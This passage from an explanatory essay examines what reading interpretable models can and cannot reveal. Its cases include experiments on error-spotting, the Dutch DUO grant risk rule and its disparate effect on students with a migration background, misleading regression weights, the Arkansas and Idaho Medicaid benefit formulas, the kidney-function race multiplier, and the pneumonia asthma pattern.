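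A later experiment suggests that plots may lead people to stop looking for mistakes too soon. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) gave 119 machine-learning practitioners a similar task with the same census data, which again included people wrongly listed as 38 and a duplicated education input. Some practitioners received ready-made plots from a GAM or from SHAP. A control group received an ordinary boosted-tree model and some hints but no plots, so they had to write code to find out how the model worked.

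People with the ready-made plots spent a fifth as much time on the task as the control group, and their answers about the data and the model were 17% less accurate. The researchers attribute this to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. A clear plot gives them such an answer almost immediately. The practitioners without plots had to run their own tests, and probably learned more about the data by doing so.

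The researchers had hoped that interactive software, which lets people change an input and see how the prediction changes, would encourage more careful thought. It didn't make people more accurate, and they found it harder work. Unlike in the survey, experience with machine learning didn't seem to protect against mistakes. People who answered accurately tended to be less confident and more skeptical.

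The control group's task was so hard that the researchers added the hints partly to keep people from dropping out. If less committed participants still dropped out more often in that group, the comparison would make the plots look more harmful than they were. The groups also worked with different models. Still, an auditor could easily apply the lesson by testing a model independently before looking at the developer's charts, much as participants in the third apartment experiment estimated the prices before they saw the model.

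### How good are people at finding errors when that is their task?

None of these experiments gave people a formula with a known error and told them to find it. Researchers have done this many times with spreadsheets and computer programs, where, as in an interpretable model, the reader can see every step.

In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko planted eight errors in a spreadsheet and asked 60 undergraduates in information systems to inspect it, with precautions to keep them from rushing. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors. They then inspected it again in groups of three, which raised the score to 83%, but only by pooling errors that members had already found. In another paper, Panko notes that people in experiments on program code catch only about half of the errors.

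The groups scored 83%, but they would have scored about 95% if every error were equally hard to see. Three people who each have a 63% chance of finding an error would all miss it only 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37). The most likely reason for the gap is that some errors are hard for everyone to see, so adding a second or third inspector of the same kind helps less than this calculation suggests. Inspectors with different backgrounds, such as a doctor and a programmer, would probably overlook different things.

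Panko's students are a fair guide to how well an auditor would check a program against its published formula, since both tasks involve comparing cells or lines with what they should contain. Professionals might do better, but they would also be working on longer programs. The 63% figure may be too optimistic for judging the formula itself, because a wrong weight is harder to spot than a spreadsheet that adds up the wrong column. A weight of 0.512 looks as reasonable as one of 0.571 to anyone who doesn't have the original paper open.

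As a rough illustration, suppose an inspector had a 63% chance of finding each of the three faults in the OxRec software, independently. The inspector would find at least one of them 95% of the time, and even one would have been enough to show that the software needed attention. But the chance of finding all three would be only 25%, or 57% for a team with an 83% chance of finding each one. An incomplete inspection could have done harm, because anyone who found the swapped formulas but missed the six-month rule would have switched short-term prisoners from the right formula to the wrong one while trying to fix the error.

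## What can a correct reading of a model still miss?

An inspector could find every error in a formula and its software and still approve a model that treats people unfairly. A formula lists its inputs, but it doesn't show which people tend to have which input values, or what happens to them after the model is applied. The Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, used a short, readable rule for more than ten years before anyone measured its effect on students from different backgrounds.

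### A points rule for home visits

Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant than those who live at home. Some claim the larger grant while still living at home, so from 2012 to June 2023 DUO used a points rule to help decide whom to investigate, usually with an unannounced home visit. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give the rule in full:

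score = education factor × (points for age and distance + adjustment)

The education factor is 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. The points for age and distance come from a table that gives fewer points to older students and those living farther from their parents. They range from 120, for someone aged 15 to 18 in the same postcode as the parents, down to 5, for someone aged 25 or over who lives more than 50 kilometers away. The adjustment adds as many as 30 points for some older students, depending partly on how old they were when they registered at an address of their own. A score of 60 or more meant high or very high risk.

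These are the scores for students aged 21 or 22 with no adjustment:

| Distance from parents | Vocational, levels 1–2 | Vocational, levels 3–4 | Higher professional | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 km | 102 | 94 | 85 | 68 |
| 2–5 km | 78 | 72 | 65 | 52 |
| 5–10 km | 66 | 61 | 55 | 44 |
| 10–20 km | 36 | 33 | 30 | 24 |
| Over 50 km | 18 | 17 | 15 | 12 |

A 21-year-old who lives 7 kilometers from her parents starts with 55 points. If she is in the lowest levels of vocational education, her score is 1.2 × 55 = 66, which is high risk. If she is at university, her score is 0.8 × 55 = 44, which is medium risk.

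The rule contains about 60 numbers, so someone at DUO could have read it in about five minutes, at five seconds per number. None is assigned to ethnicity, nationality or country of birth. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* sets out DUO's reason for each input. The agency expected younger students and those in lower levels of education to live away from home less often, and it thought students registered near their parents were more likely to be living with them. A reader who compared the numbers with these reasons would have found they matched.

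### Linking the rule to national statistics

DUO did not record where students or their parents came from. In May 2024 Statistics Netherlands supplied counts of students by origin for each education type, age group and distance, and for every combination of the three. It rounded the counts to the nearest ten and gave no information about individuals. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) analyzes the results for 248,650 students who received the larger grant in February 2014.

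Of these students, 22.0% had a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent came from outside Europe, but this group made up 43.5% of the very-high-risk category. The rule rated them as high or very high risk twice as often as it did students of Dutch origin, because two of its three inputs acted as proxies for origin.

| Input | Who got more points | Students with a non-European background | Effect on their scores |
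|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Vocational students | 63.3% at vocational levels 1–2, 13.2% at university | Raised |
| Distance | Those near their parents | Over 40% within 1 km, 11.1% beyond 50 km | Raised |
| Age | Younger students | 43.2% at ages 25–50, 22.0% overall | Lowered |

Someone reading the rule might have suspected education, but would have had little reason to guess that age worked in the opposite direction. Only the statistics could show this, and show that the effect of age was too small to cancel out the other two.

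The rule also accounted for only part of the disparity. Caseworkers went through the students in order of score and chose whom to investigate, a stage that even a perfect reading of the formula would have missed. Their instructions were, for example, to prioritize students living with relatives and exclude those in student housing. Of the 2,810 students they selected from the 2014 group, 63.2% had a non-European background, compared with about 36% expected if they had picked at random from the high-risk categories. Overall, students with a non-European background were 6.2 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be selected, and 3.0 times as likely to get a home visit that found no misuse. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced and thinks the instructions may have contributed to the disparity.

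An analysis of the right data can still be misleading if it stops at one number. In 2019, students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be in the high-risk categories. The rule gave 0 points to anyone whose distance from their parents was unknown, including many students who had themselves migrated, among them refugees. But the Dutch-born children of non-European migrants were overrepresented in the high-risk categories, and caseworkers still selected students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often.

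The data can't show whether these students misused the grant more often than others. Caseworkers investigated these students more, so they would have found more misuse among them even if the true rates were equal. A random sample would avoid this problem, but DUO's was too small for the comparison.

Holstege and colleagues tested whether software could find the affected group without data on origin. Their program grouped students by the three inputs, looking for clusters that differed in how often the rule rated them high risk. The rule rated 50% of students high risk in one cluster, which had many vocational students living near their parents, compared with 3% in the lowest cluster. This difference is largely predictable from the points table, which gives such students more points. The researchers needed the national statistics to estimate that 41% of the first cluster had a non-European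 background, compared with 10% of the other. They present the program as a starting point for experts and acknowledge that it can't establish discrimination by itself.

### The agency's defense and the cost

Journalists raised the alarm in June 2023. According to Amnesty International, they had asked 32 lawyers about students who appealed against DUO's decisions, and 367 of the 376 students had a migration background. DutchNews.nl (2023) reported that DUO replied that it did not know students' backgrounds and did not select on them. The spokesman added that the agency had not officially evaluated its fraud strategy since 2012. He did not see a reason to do so in the recent childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud.

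The defense accurately described the formula. But an agency that doesn't know its students' backgrounds also can't notice that its rule affects some groups more than others.

In November 2024 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that DUO had no objective justification for its criteria and had not evaluated how the algorithm worked (PONT Data&Privacy, *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach*, 2024). Under EU law, a neutral-looking criterion that disadvantages a protected group can be lawful if it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim, so evidence that the inputs predicted misuse would have mattered. The government conceded in an answer to the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of parliament, that the statistical link between education type and misuse was too weak to justify using education type as a criterion. A reader of the rule couldn't have known this,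 because a factor of 1.2 looks the same whether it was estimated from data or guessed.

The government apologized for indirect discrimination in March 2024, and that November it decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand that had resulted from the risk-based checks. DUO began the repayments in September 2025 and has about 10,000 files to work through. In a letter of April 2026, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, 2026), the education minister accepted that the state is also liable for damages:

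- About 12,000 people who had a home visit but no penalty will get an offer of €500.
- About 10,000 people who had to repay money or pay a fine will get an offer of €2,000 plus interest, or can choose an individual assessment.
- Up to 4,000 people visited during pilots between 2009 and 2012 can come forward for an offer on the same terms.

The minister expects this to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration, and to take until 2030. Some of the money will go to people who did misuse the grant, because the state treats all the evidence from these checks as unlawfully obtained.

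### A large weight on an irrelevant input

DUO's rule was easy to read correctly, but its readers lacked information about the students. When a model is fitted to data, readers can also misinterpret its numbers. They often mistakenly assume that an input with a large weight must be related to the outcome.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging*, show why this is wrong. Suppose one sensor records a brain signal S mixed with noise N, and a second sensor records only the noise:

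x₁ = S + N and x₂ = N

The formula S = x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal perfectly. It gives the second input a weight of −1, equal in magnitude to the first input's weight, although the second input is noise unrelated to the signal. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable because it removes unwanted variation from another input.

The same thing happens when a cook weighs flour in a bowl. Here S is the flour, N is the bowl, x₁ is the two together and x₂ is the empty bowl, all in grams.

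| Flour (S) | Flour and bowl (x₁) | Empty bowl (x₂) | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| 200 | 800 | 600 | 200 |
| 500 | 800 | 300 | 500 |
| 500 | 1,100 | 600 | 500 |

Each bowl holds 200 grams once and 500 grams once, so knowing the bowl alone doesn't help predict the amount of flour. A reader would be wrong to take the −1 to mean that heavier bowls contain less flour, and an auditor would be wrong to remove the bowl from the formula as irrelevant. The best linear formula using only x₁ predicts 350 grams whenever the scale shows 800, which is off by 150 grams whether the bowl holds 200 or 500.

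Haufe and colleagues offer a conversion that reveals which inputs are related to the model's output. It multiplies the weights by the variances and covariances of the inputs (measures of how much they vary, separately and together) and divides by the variance of the output. In the flour example, the variance is 45,000 for x₁ and 22,500 for x₂, their covariance is 22,500, and the variance of the output is 22,500. The results are

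x₁: (45,000 × 1 + 22,500 × (−1)) / 22,500 = 1

x₂: (22,500 × 1 + 22,500 × (−1)) / 22,500 = 0

The zero correctly shows that the bowl is unrelated to the flour. But the variances and covariances come from the data, so someone who has only the formula can't do this calculation.

### Inputs that share their weight

When two inputs rise and fall together, a model can divide the weight between them in many ways without changing its predictions. Suppose a lender's past applicants all started work at 20, so their years of experience equal their age minus 20. For each past applicant, the four formulas below all give the same score, but they give different scores to a new applicant who started work at 40.

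| Formula | Aged 50, started at 20 | Aged 50, started at 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × age | 5 | 5 |
| 0.1 × experience + 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.05 × age + 0.05 × experience + 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.3 × age − 0.2 × experience − 4 | 5 | 9 |

Someone checking for age discrimination would object to the first formula and might approve the second, because it doesn't mention age. The fourth seems to penalize experience. The lender can't tell from its data which formula is right, and validation on similar applicants would give the same result for all four.

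Real inputs rarely match this closely, but weaker correlations can also make the weights unstable. In a linear model with two inputs whose correlation is r, the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if the inputs were uncorrelated, or about 5 times for a correlation of 0.9 and 50 times for 0.99. Fitting the model to a new sample can then move most of the weight from one input to the other, or reverse a sign, while the predictions barely change.

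Methods that keep a model small may use one of two similar inputs and drop the other purely by chance. Krishnamoorthy's breast cancer rules, for example, used different measurements to pick out almost the same patients. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a model ignores the information in an input just because the model leaves that input out.

### A weight is not the effect of a treatment

In the invented surgery formula, the drug lowers the predicted risk for a patient with both illnesses from 35.4% to 25.0%. A doctor could easily conclude that prescribing the drug would cut this patient's risk by about 10 percentage points.

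But as with flu vaccination in Lipton's example, the weight may reflect who gets the drug. If the drug had no effect and doctors had mostly given it to fitter patients, a model with no input for fitness would still give it a negative weight. The predictions would be accurate as long as doctors kept prescribing the same way. If they started giving the drug to frail patients because of the model, those patients would be no safer, and their predicted risks would be too low.

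A weight can also understate an effect. If smoking damages the lungs and a model includes both smoking and a test of lung function, the weight for the lung test will include part of the harm from smoking. The weight for smoking then describes the difference between smokers and nonsmokers with equally healthy lungs, rather than the total harm from smoking. To find the effect of changing something, researchers need an experiment or well-supported assumptions about what causes what.

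### Different curves from the same data

A GAM does not assume that each input has a constant effect, but its curves depend on the method used to fit them. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy Are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compared several such methods on real and simulated data and found that equally accurate GAMs could show different, even contradictory, patterns for the same data.

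Two methods can fit different curves to the same data, partly because inputs overlap. If two inputs are nearly identical, a method can add a bump to one curve and subtract it from the other, leaving the total almost unchanged. Each method also tends to produce certain shapes. In the experiment by Kaur and colleagues, missing ages recorded as 38 produced a spike in the age curve. A method that fits steps can reproduce a spike at a single age, but one that fits smooth curves would tend to flatten it. The smooth curve would look more sensible, so a reader would be less likely to notice the fault in the data.

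Chang and colleagues also found that GAMs using only a few inputs, which are easier to read, can miss patterns in the data and be unfair to rare groups. They concluded that tree-based GAMs offered the best balance and appeared the most trustworthy.

Each curve in a GAM's plots still shows exactly what that GAM does with an input, which is what an auditor of a model in use needs to know. The curve is weaker evidence about the world, so an auditor who wants to know whether a pattern is real could fit several kinds of GAM and check whether the pattern appears in all of them.

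### Do readable inputs show which data to collect?

People who favor interpretable models could reply that reading the model is still the right first step. Someone who knows a model's inputs can ask which people tend to have which input values, which inputs overlap, and whether anyone has tested the inputs' effects.

The investigation of DUO partly supports this. Because the rule had only three inputs, Algorithm Audit could request the origin of students in each of the 180 combinations of education, age and distance, including unknown distances. This would have been impossible for the Durham police forest, which would have about 17 billion combinations even if each of its 34 inputs had only two values. The short rule also made the disparity easy to explain, because it showed which inputs raised scores and which lowered them.

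But auditors could detect the disparity without the formula. They needed only the rule's outputs, the caseworkers' selections and the students' origins to calculate that some students were twice as likely to be rated high risk, or 6.2 times as likely to face an investigation. They could have done the same for a secret neural network. Reading the formula also could not have led them to the caseworkers' instructions, which were applied after the formula had produced its scores.

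Being able to read the rule also didn't lead DUO to collect the data. Amnesty International found that people, including the agency's own employees, had raised concerns about discrimination between 2010 and 2023, and that DUO had not investigated those concerns properly. Amsterdam, by contrast, tested its welfare model for bias before deciding whether to adopt it.

DUO has selected students for checks at random since June 2023 and is preparing a new risk model. According to *Stand van de Uitvoering* (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, 2026), DUO does not yet have enough clean, reliable data on past checks to validate such a model. Data from the old home visits are a poor substitute, because they mostly show how much misuse inspectors found among students the old system selected.

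## Who finds the faults when nobody was assigned to look?

Nobody at DUO had the job of measuring how its rule affected different groups, and journalists uncovered the disparity by questioning lawyers about their clients. In two US states, lawyers exposed the faults in simple formulas that decided how much help disabled people could get at home. Medical students and physicians campaigned for years to remove a disputed number from an equation that doctors use to estimate kidney function, although its developers had published the number.

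### Arkansas and the missing diabetes

Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people with low incomes, pays for aides who help disabled people at home with tasks such as dressing and bathing. Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how many hours of help each person needed. In January 2016, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the state began using a procedure called Resource Utilization Groups instead.

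In 2018, Lecher reported in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (The Verge) that the procedure fits on about 20 printed pages. An assessor asks a long list of questions, and about 60 of the answers count. A flowchart then sorts the person into a category with a fixed number of hours, much as a decision tree would. Some people lost dozens of hours a month because they scored 3 instead of 4 on a single item. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, went from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition hadn't improved.

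InterRAI, a nonprofit coalition of health researchers, designed the procedure, and a software company installed it for the state. The people whose hours it set didn't know it existed, and when they asked the nurses about the cuts, the nurses blamed the computer.

Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, began getting complaints soon after the change, and in 2016 he sued the state in federal court. At the trial that October, he asked Brant Fries, InterRAI's president, whether Fries could work out the right category from one person's assessment. De Liban later told Lecher that he only wanted to understand what had changed from one year to the next. Fries worked through the answers of Ethel Jacobs, an elderly plaintiff. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted that the software had been using the wrong calculation and promised to restore her hours.

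The software company had installed a version of the procedure that did not account for diabetes. Fries later told the state that the omission had hurt about 19% of beneficiaries. He denied that it was an error, since New York used the same version, and called the choice between the two versions very marginal. The company also found that it had miscoded cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. Its president accepted that this was the company's mistake.

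Reading the version that Arkansas meant to use would not have revealed that the software left out diabetes, nor would reading the OxRec papers have revealed the swapped formulas. Someone had to work out a case and compare the answer with the software's. Fries did this quickly in a courtroom, but nobody had done it in the almost ten months that the state had been using the software. By Lecher's account, the cerebral palsy fault lasted longer and came to light only after the federal judgment.

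Appeals by beneficiaries were a poor way to find such faults. At one point, 196 people had appealed and nine had won, mostly Legal Aid clients who relied on procedural arguments. When state officials learned of the cerebral palsy error, some suggested in emails that people who hadn't appealed had given up their right to challenge the cuts. De Liban asked how anyone could have appealed against a software fault that the department hadn't noticed.

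### What the Arkansas courts decided

The courts never ruled that the procedure gave wrong answers. In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), the federal judge found that the state had not properly notified Jacobs about the cut, but he rejected her claim that the state lacked ascertainable standards for allotting hours. In an earlier order, he had protected her benefits but declined to block the assessment tool for everyone else.

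Seven other beneficiaries then sued in state court, alleging an average cut of 43%, according to Justia's summary of a later appeal, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. In May 2018 the judge ruled that the department hadn't told the public enough about the new method before adopting it. He barred its use until the department had adopted the rule properly.

The department responded with an emergency rule, and the judge held the department in contempt. New applications piled up in the meantime. Legal Aid wanted the nurses to decide again, but the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that a federal official had ruled this out, writing that his agency would not approve a "subjective methodology such as professional discretion." The department held five public hearings and adopted a permanent rule, and the judge lifted the ban in October 2018. The state moved to a different method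 in January 2019. Its supreme court later overturned the contempt finding, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in April 2019.

*Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the plaintiffs' side, describes this as a victory in which a court threw out the algorithm. The lawsuits and publicity probably hastened its end, but three months before the state replaced it, the court had allowed the state to use it again. The same account reports that the replacement system found 30% of the people in the program ineligible for any care.

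Correcting the faults would also have left many of the cuts in place. By the plaintiffs' count, about 4,000 of 8,000 people faced cuts, while the diabetes omission hurt about 19%. The procedure ranks people by need, but the state decides how many hours each category gets, so even an error-free copy of the procedure could have cut Dobbs's care. De Liban told Axios, in *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026), that the state had not projected how large the cuts would be. It could have done so by running the procedure on people already in the program and comparing the results with the nurses' decisions.

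### Idaho and the secret spreadsheet

Idaho built its own formula to set a yearly spending limit for each adult with a developmental disability. An assessor filled in a six-page form, and a spreadsheet converted the answers into dollars. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) gives part of the calculation for one woman, K.C.:

24,476.75 − 3,190.68 (for her age) + 8,881.87 (for her living situation) = 30,167.94

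Amounts for other needs then raised or lowered the total. This is a linear model, and the first number is its intercept. Anyone with the full list of amounts could have worked out a budget on a calculator.

In 2011 many budgets fell sharply, by as much as 42% according to Lecher, and people began contacting the Idaho branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Its legal director, Richard Eppink, told Stanley (*Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case*, 2017) that he had expected a simple case in which he would ask the state why the amounts had dropped and it would tell him. Officials instead refused to release the formula, saying it was a trade secret.

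The ACLU sued in January 2012, in a case called K.W. v. Armstrong. Eppink said the judge ordered the state to disclose the formula within a couple of weeks. When Eppink questioned officials under oath about how the assessments became dollar amounts, each said someone else knew.

The ACLU then hired experts to examine the formula and its data. The state had started with 3,512 participant records from 2009 and 2010. It threw out about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong, and another 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nobody in its systems. Other records were incomplete or impossible to believe, including one that listed a $24 million budget for a single participant. The state loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733 of them. Nobody found out why at the time, but a later analysis showed that the rest lacked crucial assessment data.

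The court said 66% of the records went unused, but by its own figures only 733 of 3,512 were used, which leaves 79% unused. The state argued that the remaining sample was still statistically sufficient. A sample of 733 can be large enough to fit a formula like this one, provided the missing records resemble the rest. These probably didn't, because one region had changed how it kept its records and was substantially underrepresented. Someone reading the formula, which gives every amount to the cent, would not have seen any of these problems.

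State officials estimated that the formula gave between 10% and 15% of participants too little, or 360 to 540 of the roughly 3,600 people in the program. They had never counted the number. They knew the formula needed recalibrating every year but hadn't done it. Human reviewers could once reconsider a budget, and they raised 62% of those they reviewed, but the state had abolished that step. People with inadequate budgets were more likely to ask for a review, so the 62% is not the formula's error rate.

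The state pointed out in its defense that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. The judge answered that an average participant could be satisfied while hundreds of others didn't have enough. A program manager also testified that the state had always meant to test the formula regularly but had stopped on legal advice once the lawsuit began, so the lawsuit may have prolonged the lack of testing that it exposed.

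In March 2016 the judge ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits and violated their constitutional right to due process. He relied mainly on the bad records, the missing tests and an appeals process that few participants could use without help. Eppink said his experts had found fundamental flaws in how the state had structured the formula, but the state's expert disagreed about how to fix it. The judge did not settle this statistical dispute and told the two sides to plan improvements together.

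### Fourteen years of K.W. v. Armstrong

Idaho now has one of the broadest disclosure rules for any public formula. In a *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016), the court gave any person the right to inspect and copy the state's past, present and future budget models, along with the software and data behind them. The only exception was a copyrighted questionnaire.

The state also agreed to replace the formula, aiming to do so by 2019. A working group that included the ACLU's lawyers evaluated three assessment tools, and the state chose one, the Supports Intensity Scale. In 2021 the lawyers asked to see its user's manual, and the association that publishes the tool refused to release it to participants. Nobody seems to have raised the issue of access to the manual when the tool was being chosen, although the lawsuit had begun over a secret formula. Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes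 ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023) describes the resulting order, which required the state to disclose the manual to people appealing their budgets. The association then stopped working with Idaho.

The state had missed a June 2022 court deadline. In a new *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025), the judge held the state in contempt for delaying the project without asking him, though he called the decision close and accepted that the state had made serious efforts. He had already appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps the two sides carry out the settlement. According to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026), the state had gone "back to square one" and was still looking for a new model in January 2026.

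The settlement lets the state keep using the old formula until it has a new one. To protect participants from the old formula's errors, the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare promises in *About the KW Lawsuit* that each person's budget will stay at its highest level since July 2011. The lawsuit therefore stopped the harm long before anyone repaired the formula. Eppink estimated that testing the formula cost about $50,000, and by March 2016 the court had awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers about $400,000 in fees.

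### A multiplier in plain view

The kidney case began with a published equation. Kidneys remove creatinine, a waste product of muscle, so a high level in the blood suggests that they are filtering poorly. Levey and colleagues (2009), in *A New Equation to Estimate Glomerular Filtration Rate*, presented a formula that converts creatinine into an estimated filtration rate. For a man with creatinine above 0.9 milligrams per deciliter, it is

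rate = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^(−1.209) × 0.993^age

and the equation multiplies the result by 1.159 if the patient is Black. The rate is in milliliters per minute, adjusted for body size. Healthy young adults usually have a rate above 90.

In the United States, patients who are not on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimated rate is 20 or lower. A 45-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.8 has an estimated rate of 18.0, which qualifies. If his record describes him as Black, the rate becomes 18.0 × 1.159 = 20.9, and he has to wait until his kidneys get worse and the estimate without the multiplier falls to 20 / 1.159, or about 17.3. If that rate fell by 3 a year, he would start building up waiting time about 11 months later than a patient who qualified at 20.

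Levey and colleagues included the multiplier deliberately. In the studies they used, Black participants had higher measured filtration rates, on average, than other participants with the same age, sex and creatinine. An equation published in 1999 had a similar multiplier for the same reason, and its developers suggested that Black people had more muscle on average and therefore produced more creatinine. Leaving race out of the equation would have made many Black patients' kidneys look worse than they were. Doctors might then have given them too little of a drug that the kidneys remove, or none.

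The race multiplier was in the published papers, and many laboratories printed two results on each report, one for Black patients and one for everyone else. The objections came from people who thought the multiplier shouldn't be there. Medical students at Harvard campaigned against it, and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston stopped using it in 2017. At the University of Washington, a student named Naomi Nkinsi challenged it after hearing about it in class, and the university's hospitals dropped it in 2020.

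Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020) brought the argument to a much wider medical audience in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, which criticized race adjustments across many medical calculators. They argued that race is a poor guide to a person's biology, that the evidence about muscle was doubtful, and that the adjustment could delay care for patients who already had worse outcomes. The multiplier was also the same for everyone recorded as Black, whatever their ancestry or build.

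Defenders of the multiplier replied that the average difference in the data was real, whatever its cause, and that deleting the multiplier alone would create a new error. The equation's other numbers had been fitted with the multiplier included, just as OxRec's had been fitted with the input that the Dutch probation service left out. In September 2021, a task force set up by the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation that did not use race.

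Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021) fitted that equation in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*. They compared it with the old one on people whose filtration rates researchers had measured directly. These are the median errors:

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
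| 2009, without the multiplier | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The old equation overestimated Black participants' kidney function, so the critics were right that it could delay their care. The defenders were also right that simply deleting the multiplier would have caused a larger error in the opposite direction. The 2021 equation's errors are about the same size for both groups but in opposite directions, so the gap between the groups is wider than with the multiplier (7.5 instead of 3.2). Its estimates for the other participants are also less accurate than the old equation's.

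For the 45-year-old man, the new equation gives 19.1 whatever his race. He now qualifies for the transplant list if he is Black, and still qualifies if he isn't. But a man of the same age who isn't Black and whose old estimate was 19.5 now gets about 20.6 and has to wait. A lower estimate can get a Black patient diagnosed or referred sooner, but it can also rule out certain drugs or prevent the patient from donating a kidney. Inker and colleagues found that adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made the estimates more accurate and narrowed the difference between the groups, though it requires another blood test.

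The US transplant network banned race-based estimates in 2022 and then told hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the multiplier had delayed. By March 2024, more than 14,300 people had been credited with an average of about two years of waiting time, the Associated Press reported. Because patients compete for the same kidneys, others on the list lost priority relative to them.

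### What made people look

| | Arkansas | Idaho | Kidney equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted the challenge | Cuts in hours | Cuts in budgets | The multiplier itself |
| Who pursued it | A legal aid lawyer | ACLU lawyers and their experts | Students and physicians |
| What exposed the problem | One case worked out in court | The records behind the formula | Reading the equation |
| Time in use before the challenge | Months | Months | 18 years, counting from the 1999 equation |

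People in Arkansas and Idaho noticed that something was wrong because their benefits had suddenly dropped. Comparing the new amount with the old one was enough, even if they didn't understand the formula. A person who joined either program after the change had no earlier amount and might have accepted the same faulty result as normal. Black patients who needed a transplant were in a similar position, because nobody wrote to tell them that a multiplier had kept them off the list.

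The lawsuits also let lawyers force the states to hand over documents and make officials and designers answer questions under oath, which an ordinary critic can't do. But the lawyers had to fit their complaints into legal claims, so the Arkansas courts spent years on notices and rulemaking. A lawyer can win such a case without finding any fault in the software, and De Liban found the first fault almost by accident.

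The campaign against the kidney multiplier is the best evidence among these cases that a readable form helps. A student could see the number, multiply 18 by 1.159 and explain the result to a hospital's managers, without needing a court order or the patients' data. A campaign would have been much harder to build against a neural network that had learned the same adjustment and stored it across thousands of weights. Even so, doctors had seen the multiplier for 18 years before the Boston hospital dropped it. They mostly considered it good science, and it was dropped after their view of it changed.

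### The faults nobody found

These cases are a poor guide to how common faults are, because each became known only after someone noticed a problem and had the means to pursue it. People who get too many hours of care from a formula have little reason to sue. A small error that affects everyone may never produce a complaint, and a person who loses two hours a week may not think it worth finding a lawyer. Private companies' secret formulas are also harder to examine, because the constitutional arguments that forced Idaho to disclose its spreadsheet apply to governments.

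States across the country have used similar tools to decide who receives benefits, but only a handful have faced lawsuits over them, according to The Markup (2020). Some of the other tools may work well, but others may have faults like those in Arkansas, in states where nobody asked a designer to work through a case.

The number of known cases doesn't show which of these possibilities is right. Suppose 40 states use such a tool. There will be two cases to study if 8 of the tools have serious faults and a quarter of those faults lead to a lawsuit, but also if 32 have serious faults and only one in 16 leads to a lawsuit. Finding out which is closer to the truth would require inspecting tools that nobody has complained about, ideally chosen at random.

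The known cases can also make inspection look less effective than it is. If a programmer in another state had worked out a few cases by hand before the software went into use and found that it ignored diabetes, the company would have installed the right version, and no beneficiary, lawyer or journalist would have heard about the mistake.

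## What has deliberate inspection of interpretable models found?

In a few published inspections, researchers found faults before anyone used the model. The best known grew out of a mid-1990s project on pneumonia.

### Asthma as a good sign

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method produced readable if-then rules, one of which predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma.

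The rule was true of the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But if doctors had used the rule to decide whom to admit, they might have turned away patients with asthma, whose lower death rate depended on that care.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to correct it, for instance by retraining without asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what other similar patterns the networks contained, so they used logistic regression. It also gave asthma a negative weight, but they could change that weight to zero or a positive number.

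Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a GAM to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. They shifted each curve to average zero across patients, so any point below zero lowers the predicted risk. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* says chest pain was missed because the rule-based method had produced no rule about it. But the logistic regression probably had a weight for chest pain, which anyone on the project could have read.

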